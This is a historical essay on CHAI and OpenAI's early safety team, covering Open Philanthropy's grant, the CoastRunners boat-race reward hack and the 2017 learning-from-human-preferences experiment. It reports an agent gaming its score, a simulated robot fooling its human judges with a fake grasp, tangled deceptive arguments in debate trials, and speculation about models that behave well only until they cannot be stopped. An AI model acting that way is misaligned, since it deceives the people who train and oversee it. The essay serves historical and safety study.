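| Dylan Hadfield-Menell | 2013–2020 | Assistant professor at MIT |
| Jaime Fernández Fisac | 2013–2018 | Assistant professor at Princeton |
| Rohin Shah | 2014–2020 | Research scientist at Google DeepMind |
| Michael Dennis | 2016–2023 | Researcher at Google DeepMind |
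| Smitha Milli | 2017–2022 | Research scientist at Meta |
| Adam Gleave | 2017–2023 | Founder of FAR AI, a safety research organisation |
| Dan Hendrycks | 2018–2022 | Director of the Center for AI Safety |
| Daniel Filan | Not given | Research manager at MATS |

Shah, who now leads Google DeepMind's safety team, began his doctorate working on programs that write programs. He joined CHAI in his fourth year, after deciding that safety was important. This was close to what Open Philanthropy had hoped for, although he might have entered the field another way. While at CHAI, he also started the Alignment Newsletter, a weekly summary of new research that grew out of emails within the centre.

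By the 2020–21 academic year, CHAI was funding and training 25 to 30 doctoral students, according to Founders Pledge. In January 2021, Open Philanthropy renewed its support with a second five-year grant, more than twice the size of the launch grant. Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)* gives the amount as $11,955,246, as updated in April 2024. CHAI remained heavily dependent on Open Philanthropy. The forum entry *Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence* lists over $17.1 million from Open Philanthropy by June 2022, and less than $1 million from two other donors.

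The second grant was due to run until about the beginning of 2026, and CHAI was still active that year. Its faculty now also included Emma Pierson, who studies inequality and healthcare and planned to take doctoral students from autumn 2025, and Serina Chang, who works on AI and public health. The annual workshop has grown from 85 people in May 2019 to about 250 invitations for the tenth, which CHAI scheduled for 4 to 7 June 2026 in Pacific Grove, California (CHAI, *10th Annual Center for Human-Compatible AI Workshop*, 2026). The call for posters still included assistance games, the family of problems to which CIRL belongs, but also covered the safety of large language models, interpretability and AI governance.

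## OpenAI: a safety team of two by mid-2017

OpenAI made safety part of its public purpose more than eight months before CHAI opened, but it was slow to hire safety staff. In July 2017, nineteen months after OpenAI launched, its safety team had two people out of a staff of roughly 55.

### A founding purpose without safety staff

OpenAI's co-chairs, Elon Musk and Sam Altman, had both called AI a danger to humanity before the organisation existed. Musk called it humanity's "biggest existential threat" in October 2014, according to the Timelines wiki's *Timeline of OpenAI*. Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote in February 2015 that superhuman AI was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. In emails from November 2015, made public through Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI, Altman proposed requiring the board's approval to release any technology that could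 compromise humanity's safety.

The launch statement of 11 December 2015 was milder. In it, Greg Brockman, the chief technology officer, and Ilya Sutskever, the research director, wrote that AI should be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) reproduced the text that day, and MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quoted the same words the next day. The copy now on OpenAI's website, *Introducing OpenAI* (2015), lacks the word "safely", so anyone who relies on it will miss that the founders put a limit on sharing from the first day. It is unclear when or why OpenAI removed the word.

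Brockman and Sutskever also warned that human-level AI could do great damage if people built or used it incorrectly. But they described no programme of safety research and gave none of the nine founding researchers and engineers a safety role. Money was not an obvious obstacle, since donors had committed $1 billion and OpenAI expected to spend only a tiny fraction of it in the next few years.

On 9 January 2016 the research team took questions on Reddit, and someone asked whether OpenAI would have an ethics team or rely on its researchers' judgment. Sutskever replied, in an answer Futurism reprinted, that it would build an ethics committee, starting with Musk and Altman. He expected the problem of controlling AI to become important "at some point". He gave the example of a capable robot whose reward function is itself a large neural network, so that nobody can easily predict what it will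 try to do. He said such systems could not be built yet. Seventeen months later, OpenAI's safety researchers were training far simpler, simulated robots on rewards that a neural network had learned.

### When Amodei and Christiano joined

The founders already knew people who wanted to work on safety. Dario Amodei, Paul Christiano and Chris Olah attended a dinner around July 2015 at which Altman, Musk, Brockman and Sutskever discussed starting a laboratory, according to *Timeline of OpenAI*. None of the three was a founding member that December.

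In an interview with Wiblin (2017), *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world*, Amodei said he joined OpenAI around July 2016. He said he chose it because it had talented researchers and was a good place to think about safety alongside ongoing AI research.

Christiano's arrival is harder to date because he joined twice. In *Team update*, Brockman welcomed him as a Berkeley doctoral student who had written extensively about AI safety. The post is undated, but Plushcap's *OpenAI on HN*, a list of OpenAI posts discussed on the forum Hacker News, has one with that title on 25 May 2016. It has another with the same title on 16 August, which fits OpenAI's post welcoming Amodei.

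*Team update*, a later post from when OpenAI had 45 people, lists Christiano among several former interns who had become full-time staff. *Timeline of OpenAI* dates this to January 2017. Brockman's earlier post also included another of these former interns, Prafulla Dhariwal, described as an undergraduate at MIT. Brockman had evidently welcomed interns and permanent staff together without distinguishing them.

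In June 2016, then, Christiano was a Berkeley student interning at OpenAI. This explains both his Berkeley affiliation on *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and why later biographies, such as Filan's (2021) introduction to a podcast interview with him, date his time at OpenAI from 2017.

OpenAI's first safety researcher therefore arrived by late May 2016 if internships count, or in about July 2016 if only permanent jobs do. OpenAI published its first technical safety paper, written jointly with Google Brain, in June. It did not have two people whose main job was safety until January 2017, while DeepMind's group had at least two by November 2016. *Timeline of OpenAI* lists Amodei as team lead for AI safety from July 2016, so he seems to have been the team's only permanent member for about six months.

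### The third hire

By July 2017, Amodei himself was calling the group the safety team. He told Wiblin that it was "so far, myself and Paul Christiano", and that a third person would join in a few weeks.

This was very probably Geoffrey Irving. On 13 August, about three weeks after Wiblin published the interview, *The New York Times* ran a story on the safety work of Amodei, Christiano and Irving at OpenAI. Irving had co-led a project at Google Brain on neural networks that prove theorems, according to LawZero's *Geoffrey Irving*. His start date at OpenAI does not seem to be public, so the identification depends on the timing and the absence of other candidates.

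Two people out of 55 is less than 4% of the staff. Interest in safety at OpenAI was slightly wider than this figure suggests, since John Schulman, a founding member, had co-written *Concrete Problems*, and Amodei said that a significant fraction of his colleagues were interested in safety work or at least supported it. The share of staff time spent on safety research was smaller, however, because Amodei also worked on how AI organisations might cooperate with each other and with policymakers, and on machine-learning projects that he took up partly to stay current.

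OpenAI had meanwhile made its mission more explicit. When it had 60 full-time staff, it published a page stating that its purpose was to build safe AGI and spread the benefits as widely and evenly as possible. Most of the staff were then working on making AI more capable.

### The boat race

The small team's best-known early result came from Universe, which OpenAI had built for general research and released on 5 December 2016. Universe let an agent play thousands of browser games by looking at the pixels on the screen and sending mouse and keyboard actions. Amodei wanted to use it to study safety by training an agent on one racing game, moving it to another, and watching how it went wrong, but one agent went wrong before it was moved.

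Jack Clark and Amodei described the case, which involved the boat-racing game CoastRunners, on 21 December in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). Most people would say the aim is to finish quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. The researchers assumed that a high score would mean a good race, so they used the score as the reward and included the game in an internal test of how well agents learn racing games.

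The agent found an isolated lagoon with three targets that reappeared shortly after a boat hit them. It learned to turn in a wide circle, timing each pass to hit the targets just as they reappeared. Although it crashed into other boats, repeatedly caught fire, and went the wrong way along the track, it scored higher than a boat could by completing the course normally, and on average 20% higher than human players.

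The arithmetic behind this is simple. Suppose that each target is worth v points, that a circle of the lagoon takes τ seconds, and that a boat racing properly hits N targets in T seconds. An agent that wants as many points as possible in a fixed time should stay in the lagoon whenever

3v/τ > N·v/T.

If a circle with three targets took 6 seconds and a race offered 30 targets in 90 seconds, the agent would hit 0.5 targets per second in the lagoon and about 0.33 in the race. The fires and collisions are not in the formula, so they lower the agent's score only if they slow it down. The learning algorithm had worked, finding a very good solution to the problem the researchers had actually set.

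Clark and Amodei suggested three remedies. An agent could imitate recordings of people playing, nearly all of whom would try to finish the race. People could judge the agent's attempts, and even a very small amount of this feedback might have stopped it from circling. Or an agent could train on many similar games and infer that the goal of a race is usually to finish. They warned that an agent trained this last way, on many games that deducted only a few points for leaving the road, might conclude that leaving the road never matters much, even where it does. OpenAI and DeepMind tested the second remedy, human feedback, within six months.

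The boat race was a limited experiment. Clark and Amodei did not report which algorithm they used, how many training runs ended this way, or how many people they compared the agent with. It still became the standard illustration of reward hacking, partly because anyone could watch a real agent on video, whereas the cleaning robot in *Concrete Problems* was imaginary. Viewers also need no knowledge of machine learning to see that a burning boat going in circles is not winning a race. The failure was also unintended, since experienced researchers had chosen a reward that looked sensible, and the agent scored well on it.

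DeepMind turned the race into one of its gridworlds in 2017 and used it again in an essay (DeepMind, 2020). The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harm and near-harm from AI, lists the race as Incident 65. Broadview Press' *Case Study* (2025), a teaching case, has a question for students about what the race implies for self-driving cars and robotics.

Some details have changed in the retelling. The points for hitting targets were the game's own score, but DeepMind's essay treats them as a "shaping" reward, an extra that guides an agent towards the real goal, which could suggest that the researchers had added them. The agent was only ever part of an experiment, but the database classes the timing of the incident as "post-deployment". The example is weaker evidence about advanced AI than its fame suggests, because the agent concealed nothing and anyone who watched it for a minute could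 see the fault.

Universe did not last. By July 2017 OpenAI was giving it less emphasis because the games and the learning programs ran out of sync, which made training much harder. Amodei called Universe a little ahead of its time.

### Open Philanthropy's $30 million

In March 2017, Open Philanthropy, the largest funder of AI safety work, announced a $30 million grant to OpenAI, to be paid in three yearly installments of $10 million (Open Philanthropy, 2017). This was more than it had ever given anyone. By comparison, CHAI's launch grant had been worth about $1.1 million a year.

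OpenAI had first asked Open Philanthropy for money for safety research. Open Philanthropy instead proposed general support, which OpenAI could spend on anything. In return, Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's executive director, would join OpenAI's board and oversee its safety and governance work jointly with one other member. The other directors were Musk and Altman, according to MIRI's April newsletter (2017). Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and to argue for alignment research, analysis of future policy problems, and good basic research.

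Open Philanthropy said openly that it was mainly paying for a relationship with OpenAI. It thought general support would probably do some good by itself, but said the case for the grant depended on the chance to influence how OpenAI approached safety. It wanted to be close to an industrial laboratory that was explicitly trying to build transformative AI, was advancing the state of the art, and employed top researchers. Only OpenAI and DeepMind clearly qualified. It expected that people could do safety research effectively at such laboratories, and that the laboratories would make the subject more respectable elsewhere.

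The grant was large because Open Philanthropy thought transformative AI might arrive within 20 years. It reasoned that OpenAI would then probably have far more influence on the outcome than any organisation that worked only on reducing risk. Open Philanthropy could not plan in detail for events more than ten years away, but it expected a seat inside an important laboratory to be useful in many different futures. It was willing to spend a lot on a small chance of a very large effect.

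Open Philanthropy thought OpenAI's emphasis at launch on distributing AI broadly might turn out to be wrong, for instance if laboratories needed to keep some breakthroughs secret to prevent misuse or accidents. By March 2017 it knew of no clear remaining disagreement with OpenAI, whose leaders had changed their position. In March 2016 Brockman had cleared a statement to *Wired* with Musk, which said that OpenAI might withhold dangerous technologies in the long term.

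Amodei and Christiano, who made up OpenAI's entire safety team, were also technical advisers to Open Philanthropy. They lived in the same house as its director, Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy disclosed all of this, and also that OpenAI staff had reviewed its announcement before publication. It said that its view of OpenAI and DeepMind as the best candidates relied heavily on its technical advisers. Two of those advisers worked for the organisation that got the money, so despite the disclosure their advice was not independent, though it may well have been right.

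### Did the grant help a race?

Benjamin Hoffman, a blogger who had once shared a house with Christiano, attacked both the grant and the laboratory. In *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, which readers were debating by early April 2017, he set out a dilemma: either OpenAI's research was leading towards superintelligence or it wasn't.

Hoffman argued that if OpenAI's research was leading towards superintelligence, then OpenAI had made the world more dangerous by becoming a close competitor of DeepMind. Two laboratories in a close race both have a reason to hurry and cut corners, while a laboratory with a comfortable lead can stop to check its work. Publishing the results would also help other competitors, who might care less about safety. Hoffman thought it more likely that the research was not leading towards superintelligence, in which case OpenAI was drawing money, attention and talent away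 from groups that worked directly on the long-term problem. He noted that Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI was larger than its recent grants to MIRI, FHI, the Future of Life Institute and CHAI put together, and that it would take up much of the time Karnofsky had for AI safety.

Commenters on the post disputed that the race was two-sided. One pointed out that Google Brain, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu all had large AI research groups before OpenAI existed. Another, Andrew Schreiber, agreed that an arms race was brewing but thought AlphaGo had done far more to cause it, because its victory over Lee Sedol had alarmed governments and scientists in Asia. A third argued that researchers listen more readily to warnings from an organisation that also does excellent machine learning, an advantage MIRI had never had. Open Philanthropy's own reasoning was similar.

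Hoffman's racing argument is stronger against the founding of OpenAI than against the grant. OpenAI was already fifteen months old, had rich backers, and would have kept competing with DeepMind without it. But each yearly payment was larger than OpenAI's entire spending on cloud computing in 2017, which *Timeline of OpenAI* gives as $7.9 million. And since the grant was unrestricted, OpenAI did not have to spend it on safety.

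The funder's case for the grant depended on having influence at OpenAI, and that case soon weakened. In the same month as the grant, Brockman and others began drafting a plan for reaching AGI and concluded that OpenAI could not remain a non-profit. It created a profit-making company in 2019, and Microsoft invested $1 billion. A donor giving $10 million a year was bound to matter less to an organisation that needed that much money. Karnofsky may still have changed decisions as a director, but his effect is difficult to trace from outside.

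Hoffman had also found it puzzling that one organisation would both advance AI and try to make it safe. The two goals proved harder to separate than either side had assumed. In *Gods and Demons*, a chapter of her history of OpenAI, Hao (2025) names several safety projects that later brought the company commercial success. These included work on scaling laws, which predict how much a model improves with more data and computing power, and on training models from human feedback. Many of the people who worried most about AI came to feel that OpenAI had used their research for the opposite of what they intended.

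### From a team of three to Anthropic

The safety team soon had some say in other matters. In January 2018, OpenAI's leaders were considering an initial coin offering, a way to raise money by selling a new digital currency. Altman told Musk that members of the safety team were worried about the offering's possible future risks. The leaders had dropped the idea by late March, though the emails as summarised in *Timeline of OpenAI* do not show that the team's concerns were the reason.

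In May 2018, Irving, Christiano and Amodei published a proposal for supervising systems on questions too complicated for a person to judge directly. Two AI agents would debate the answer in short turns, and a human judge would decide which of them had given the most true and useful information. They hoped a person could recognise a good rebuttal without being able to produce one. In a small test with images of handwritten digits, the judge was a program that saw only a few pixels, and it was considerably more accurate when two agents competed to convince it.

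Debates between people went less well. In an August 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a career-advice non-profit, Irving recalled hiring Beth Barnes, who had people argue over physics problems in front of a judge who had not seen the problems. A dishonest debater could win with an argument so long and tangled that neither side could find the mistake, and the honest debater could say only that there was probably a flaw somewhere. Irving said there was still no good solution to this tactic.

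Irving also remembered an early disagreement with Amodei, which they sketched on blackboards in 2018 or 2019. Amodei expected that a model trained on plenty of good behaviour would keep behaving well as it grew. Irving thought that going from human-level to superhuman ability might change how a model generalises, and that no data from weaker models could show whether it would.

By then Amodei no longer ran the safety team. He became OpenAI's research director in September 2018 and led development of the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3. Meanwhile, safety research had spread across several groups. At different times before 2021, Irving led a group called Reflection, Olah led the interpretability group, Clarity, and Christiano led the language model alignment team. A reliable total for 2020 does not seem to be public.

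Amodei left at the end of that year and founded Anthropic with several colleagues, including Olah. According to Hao, they disagreed with Altman and other executives over how seriously to take the possibility that AI could devastate civilisation. Amodei also objected to Altman's conduct, including a lack of openness about the deal with Microsoft, and thought such conduct could endanger humanity in someone with so much power over AI. Most of OpenAI's interpretability work stopped after the split, although its year-end announcement quoted Altman as saying that the company's focus on safety research had never been stronger. Christiano left in 2021 and founded the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit.

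The departures gave Hoffman's argument about racing some support he had not foreseen, because people who had joined OpenAI to make AI safe ended up creating another leading competitor.

### The superalignment team and after

OpenAI made its most ambitious attempt at a safety team in 2023, with a group called superalignment that was meant to find ways of controlling AI systems much more capable than people. Its leaders were Sutskever and Jan Leike, whom DeepMind had hired as a researcher in 2016. Both resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team, which had lasted less than a year. Leike wrote publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

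Others followed them, including Schulman. Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, reported an estimate from Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had resigned that April, that about 30 people had been working on AGI safety and only about 16 remained. Kokotajlo was a critic of the company by then, but Goldman also named many of the people who had left. Some of those who stayed had moved to teams where they could continue similar work. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company was proud of its safety record.

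Goldman also wrote that OpenAI had employed a large number of AGI safety researchers since its founding. Amodei's July 2017 count of two contradicts this. Even the 16 who were left in 2024 were eight times as many, although the company had grown by a much larger factor.

On 9 September 2026, OpenAI brought back Christiano, one of the safety team's original two members. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he would join the boards of both the company and the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls it. According to the Foundation's announcement, he became a full member of the Foundation's board but only a non-voting observer on the company's. He also joined the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which oversees safety practices throughout OpenAI. He was still advising the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, where he had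 worked on testing advanced models, and agreed to take no part there in model evaluations or in anything that concerned OpenAI.

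## The first joint experiment: learning from human preferences, June 2017

Paul Christiano's best-known work from his time at OpenAI, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, came out in June 2017, when he and Dario Amodei were still OpenAI's entire safety team. They worked with Tom Brown, also of OpenAI, and with Jan Leike, Miljan Martic and Shane Legg of DeepMind. They trained simulated robots and Atari agents by having people watch pairs of short video clips and pick the better one, instead of giving the agents a score. This was the first large experiment by either team. Developers later trained chatbots in much the same way, and researchers now call the method reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

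### How the collaboration began

Christiano had been writing about the idea since 2015. In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023), he recalled that before 2017 most machine-learning researchers he talked to, and many people in alignment, thought it impractical to train AI on expensive human judgements. He was more interested in what would go wrong once the method worked, for example if people could no longer tell whether a system's actions had good results. But few researchers wanted to discuss the deeper flaws of a method they didn't expect to work, so he set out to build a basic version.

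He first considered a demonstration with a program in place of the human judge. Amodei, his manager, persuaded him that real people would be more convincing.

It is less clear how DeepMind became involved. Leike had already co-written a related 2016 workshop paper on agents that must accept a penalty to observe their reward. *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017) presented the experiment as the first result of a collaboration with OpenAI on technical safety, and Leike told Wiblin and Harris that the two laboratories had only just begun working together.

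How the six authors divided the work does not seem to be public either. The people who judged the clips had instructions to send problems to "@tom", so Brown probably ran that part of the work. Three other members of DeepMind's safety group, Laurent Orseau, Pedro Ortega and Victoria Krakovna, read drafts. Brown had moved to Google Brain by the time the paper was published at a conference in December, and the conference version includes a note that he had done the work at OpenAI.

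The announcements also help to date the teams. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), posted on 13 June, mentioned "DeepMind's safety team" and "OpenAI's safety team", so OpenAI was publicly referring to its own safety team more than five weeks before Amodei's July interview appeared.

### Why learn a reward from people?

Amodei contrasted games such as Go, where a short program can determine who won, with ordinary tasks whose goals are hard to write down. He gave Wiblin the example of a personal assistant, which should make its user's life easier without, for instance, passing private information to the user's boss.

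A person could demonstrate the task for the agent to copy, but not if people cannot do the task themselves, such as controlling a robot with many joints and an unfamiliar body. A person could also reward the agent directly, but deep reinforcement learning can require hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, which is too much for anyone to watch.

Christiano and colleagues had people judge a small sample of the agent's behaviour and trained a neural network to predict their judgements of the rest. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* had proposed a learned predictor of this kind a year earlier. Christiano's team described its method as a special case of Berkeley's cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, one in which the human can help the robot only by stating preferences.

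Several groups had already trained systems on people's ratings or rankings, but on much simpler tasks. In the work closest to the new method, the movements had only four degrees of freedom, and researchers had chosen by hand which features the reward could depend on. The 2017 experiment included robots with dozens of degrees of freedom and Atari agents that learned from the screen image.

### How the method works

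The system has two neural networks. One is the agent's policy, which chooses its actions. The other is the reward predictor, which takes in what the agent observes and does at each step and outputs a number, r̂. The agent receives this number as its reward. Training then repeats three steps, which run at the same time:

1. The agent acts, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts its policy so that it collects more predicted reward.
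2. A person sees two clips of the agent's behaviour, each one to two seconds long. The person chooses the better clip, declares a tie, or answers "can't tell", in which case the system discards the pair.
3. The system adjusts the predictor to fit the person's choices.

The agent starts by moving at random, so the first clips show little useful behaviour, though one robot may fall slightly less badly than another. The person's choices push the agent towards the better fall. The next clips show somewhat better behaviour, and the person can then make finer distinctions.

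The third step requires a formula that connects rewards to choices. Let S₁ be the sum of the predicted rewards over all the steps in clip 1, and S₂ the sum for clip 2. The predicted probability that the person prefers clip 1 is

P = e^(S₁) / (e^(S₁) + e^(S₂)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(S₁ − S₂))).

The probability depends only on the difference between the two sums, much as the gap between two chess players' ratings gives the chance that one will beat the other.

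The loss measures how badly the prediction fits the person's answer:

loss = −μ₁ · ln P − μ₂ · ln(1 − P).

If the person chose clip 1, μ₁ is 1 and μ₂ is 0. If the person chose clip 2, the values are reversed, and for a tie both are ½. Training changes the predictor to reduce the total loss over all the comparisons.

Suppose the predicted rewards add up to 2 for clip 1 and 1 for clip 2. Then P is e² / (e² + e), or about 0.73. If the person prefers clip 1, the loss is −ln 0.73, or 0.31. If the person prefers clip 2, it is −ln 0.27, or 1.31. Disagreement also changes the predictor more, because the size of the loss's gradient with respect to S₁ − S₂ is proportional to the error in the probability, which is 0.73 when the person disagrees and 0.27 when the person agrees. If the person rates the clips as equal, the loss is 0.81, which training can reduce to 0.69 at best by making the two sums equal.

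People sometimes press the wrong key, even when one clip is obviously better. If the two sums differed by 10, a single slip would produce a loss of about 10 and could distort the predictor. The team therefore assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, which replaces P with 0.9 · P + 0.05 and limits the loss from any single answer to about 3.

The team usually trained three predictors on different random samples of the answers and averaged their outputs. The system drew ten times as many pairs of clips as it needed and asked people to compare the pairs on which the three predictions varied most.

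### Learning without the score

The team tested the method on eight simulated robot tasks and on seven Atari games, the same seven as in DeepMind's 2013 DQN preprint. Every task and game has a known reward, so the team could hide it from the agent and later use it to measure what the agent had learned.

To hide the reward, the team covered the score on the games' screens with a black rectangle, because an agent could learn to read it. In the usual version of some robot tasks, a run ends when the robot falls over. The team removed this too, because it gives the agent a clue that falling matters.

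Contractors who knew nothing about the algorithm made most of the comparisons. Before comparing clips of Atari games, they played for five minutes. Their instructions were to choose the clip in which "better things happen" and to ignore how the agent got into its situation. Each comparison took three to five seconds on average, so an experiment needed between 30 minutes and five hours of human time.

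For comparison, the team trained some agents on the real reward. It also ran the method with a program that answered every question according to the real reward, which let the team separate the limits of the method from human error.

On the robot tasks, agents trained with 700 human comparisons did nearly as well as agents trained on the real reward. Depending on the task, human answers ranged from half as useful as simulated ones to about equally useful. With 1,400 simulated answers, agents did slightly better than those trained on the real reward, perhaps because the predictor also learned to reward behaviour that usually leads to success. Human answers worked clearly better than simulated ones for Ant, a four-legged robot, because people were told to prefer robots that were standing upright. The real reward also included a bonus for standing upright, but the bonus helped less.

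The Atari games were harder, even with 5,500 human comparisons for each.

| Game | Result compared with training on the real score |
|---|---|
| BeamRider, Pong | Simulated answers matched it or came close, with only 3,300 comparisons |
| Seaquest, Qbert | Simulated answers came close in the end but learned more slowly; with human answers, the Qbert agent never got past the first level |
| Space Invaders, Breakout | Simulated answers never matched it, though the agents improved a good deal |
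| Enduro | Human answers did better than the real score |

In Enduro, a driving game, an agent scores by overtaking other cars, which it rarely manages by moving at random. People rewarded any progress towards overtaking, so the agent could start learning before it first overtook a car. In Qbert, short clips may have been too confusing for people to judge. Leike and colleagues were blunter in DeepMind's announcement, writing that the system failed to work at all in a couple of games, including Breakout.

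The results with real people are less certain than those with simulated answers, because each comes from a single run rather than an average of three or five. Time was also short, so one author made the comparisons for two of the robot tasks. But real people's answers worked about as well as simulated ones in most of the games, so the main result does not depend on perfect answers.

The method greatly reduced how much people had to watch. In an Atari game, 5,500 pairs of 25-step clips cover 275,000 steps, about 0.55% of the 50 million the agent trained for. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 answers would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, and a day of computing about $25. They concluded that there was little left to gain from asking fewer questions. Three of them wrote in DeepMind's announcement that the number would have to fall before the method could be used on real problems.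 Both can be true, since a video game needs only an hour or two of a contractor's time, but real problems may need experts, whose time may be expensive.

### The backflip

The method was meant to teach behaviour for which nobody had written a reward. The best-known example is a backflip by Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. Most people can recognise a backflip, but few can do one, and it is hard to write a formula for one using joint angles and speeds. The robot learned to flip, land upright and repeat after about 900 comparisons. These took less than an hour of a person's time, while the robot accumulated about 70 hours of simulated experience.

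OpenAI also wrote a reward function for the backflip by hand. It rewarded backward rotation, with bonuses that depended on height and movement. It took two hours to write, and the resulting flip worked but was much less elegant than the one learned from human preferences.

The team also used 800 comparisons to train a two-legged robot to move forward on one leg, and about 1,300 to train an Enduro agent to stay level with other cars instead of passing them. The Enduro agent stayed level much of the time, but changes in the background disrupted its driving.

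These three demonstrations are weaker evidence than the tests with a hidden score, because the authors made the comparisons themselves and had no real reward to measure success against, so they could judge it only by watching the videos. Unlike those tests, however, the demonstrations show that the method can teach something new.

### What each part contributed

The team then removed or changed one part of the method at a time, using simulated answers. Several of its choices turned out to matter a great deal:

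- **Comparisons throughout training.** Agents did badly when all the comparisons came from the beginning of training.
- **Clips instead of single frames.** On the robot tasks, judging single frames would have required many more comparisons to get the same result. Longer clips told the predictor more per clip but less per frame, so the team used the shortest clips that people could take in without spending most of their time working out what was going on.
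- **Comparisons instead of scores.** On the robot tasks, learning from comparisons worked much better than learning from the true total reward of each clip, probably because the size of the rewards varied so much. In the Atari games, neither was consistently better. The team had also found that people gave more consistent comparisons than scores.

Asking about the pairs on which the predictors disagreed was less successful, and on some tasks it did worse than choosing pairs at random. Disagreement indicates that the predictors are uncertain, but an answer that resolves the uncertainty doesn't necessarily help the agent. The team called its approach a crude approximation.

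### Endless rallies and a fake grasp

When the comparisons stopped early, some Pong agents learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, so they hit the ball back and forth indefinitely. Leike told Wiblin and Harris that the agent had reached situations unlike those in the clips people had judged, where the predictor kept assigning rewards with no indication that they were unreliable. *Concrete Problems* had warned about this weakness of learned rewards.

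The remedy was to keep asking people to compare clips. A person who sees a rally in which nobody scores can prefer a clip in which the agent scores, and this corrects the predictor's mistake. Leike also suggested a mechanism to detect unfamiliar situations, but the team had not tried it.

OpenAI's announcement described a more troubling failure. A simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object learned instead to put its hand between the object and the camera, which fooled the people judging the clips into thinking it was grasping the object. The predictor correctly predicted their choices, but those choices were based on a mistake about what the robot was doing, so more comparisons of the same kind would have reinforced the trick.

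OpenAI fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene to make depth easier to judge. The fix depended on somebody noticing the trick and finding a way to expose it, which is easy enough with a robot hand but much harder with a long legal argument or a large computer program. The experiment greatly reduced the amount of human judgement needed for training but did not make that judgement more accurate, and it left unsolved most of the problem that *Concrete Problems* had called scalable oversight.

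People at OpenAI disagreed about whether this was safety research. Amodei told Wiblin that some colleagues said the paper had shown them what he meant by concrete safety work, while others saw ordinary machine learning with no clear connection to much more advanced AI. He accepted that the sceptics might be right, in which case, he said, the team would have done some useful machine learning and would have to work on safety later. The sceptics had a point about the Atari results, which matter mainly as engineering. The fake grasp is hard to dismiss that way, because the agent had learned behaviour that deceived the people training it, although nobody had programmed it to and it had no understanding of deception.

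### From robots to chatbots

In mid-2017 Christiano tried the method on language models with Alec Radford, another OpenAI researcher, but the models were not good enough to justify continuing. Geoffrey Irving, who joined OpenAI that summer, also thought language was the most important place to test the method, and in 2018 he started a larger team to do so. The team finished its first project in 2019, well behind Christiano's original target of the first half of 2018.

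The same procedure works for language with few changes. A person compares two pieces of text that the model wrote in response to the same request, instead of two clips. A predictor learns from these choices, and reinforcement learning trains the model to write text with a higher predicted reward. OpenAI next used this method to improve summaries, and put much more effort into choosing and supervising the people who compared them.

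In early 2022 OpenAI used the method to train InstructGPT, a version of its language model GPT-3 that followed instructions better. Ryan Lowe led the effort to put RLHF into OpenAI's products. Christiano again co-wrote the InstructGPT paper, as did Leike, who had moved from DeepMind to OpenAI. ChatGPT, which OpenAI trained in a similar way, came out that November.

The safety team's interest in human feedback may also have helped to make language models bigger. In the filmed conversation that Anthropic published, one of its founders, apparently Amodei, said that the "whole reason" for scaling up OpenAI's models was that the existing ones were not smart enough for RLHF to work on. This is probably an exaggeration, since another founder immediately added that the safety team had also done the scaling work to forecast progress in AI, so that people would take safety seriously. But the remark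 suggests that safety research at OpenAI was one cause of the large language models that followed, as well as a response to progress elsewhere.

### Did RLHF make AI more dangerous?

Some people concerned about AI risk came to think RLHF had done more harm than good, because it made language models easier to sell and attracted money to the field. Christiano replied in January 2023, two months after ChatGPT came out. He argued that simply training a model on good examples worked nearly as well, and that other companies would have developed RLHF eventually. His "wild guess" was that his work on RLHF and early language models had brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

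A commenter on Christiano's post disagreed, arguing that RLHF was roughly the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT had sped up AI research as much as another $10 billion of investment would have. Christiano replied that ChatGPT succeeded because anyone could talk to it and because the public had not noticed how good language models had become.

Neither estimate is based on a measurement, though Christiano had some evidence. OpenAI had released one version of GPT-3.5 trained on good examples and another trained with RLHF, and the comparisons he had seen suggested a real but modest difference. This supports his view that ChatGPT could have succeeded without RLHF, but it does not show that OpenAI would have released a chatbot at the same time if its safety researchers had never worked on one of the main ways to train it.

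Another objection is that RLHF hides problems without solving them. A model trained on human judgements learns to avoid behaviour that looks bad, but it can still do things that look fine and are bad. Christiano agreed that this happens, but he thought it made RLHF worth studying. Because RLHF has been implemented, researchers can deliberately train a model with a judge who is easy to mislead, then use a better judge to find the bad behaviour that the first one missed.

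The deepest disagreement is about systems more capable than the people judging them. Such a system might behave well in training only because that serves some other aim, then act on that aim when it can no longer be stopped. Christiano thought the arguments made this plausible, perhaps as likely as not, but did not justify 90% confidence. If the pessimists are right, RLHF was the first step in an approach that will not work. Christiano considered the question open and thought only experiments could settle it.

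### Looking good and being good

Developers now reward language models for correct work as well as for responses people prefer. Sholto Douglas of Anthropic told Patel (2025) that reinforcement learning in language models had "finally worked", and could make them as reliable as a human expert given the right feedback loop. Such a loop is easiest to build where a computer can check the result, for example by running a program's tests or comparing a calculation with a known answer.

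Human judgement is still needed for much of what people ask of a chatbot. The RLHF Book's lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data* describes preferences as what developers turn to when a question has no right answer, such as which of two poems is better or which tone is kinder. Human feedback suits such questions because what people think of an answer is a large part of what makes it good. The lecture still treats preferences as an imperfect way to formulate the problem.

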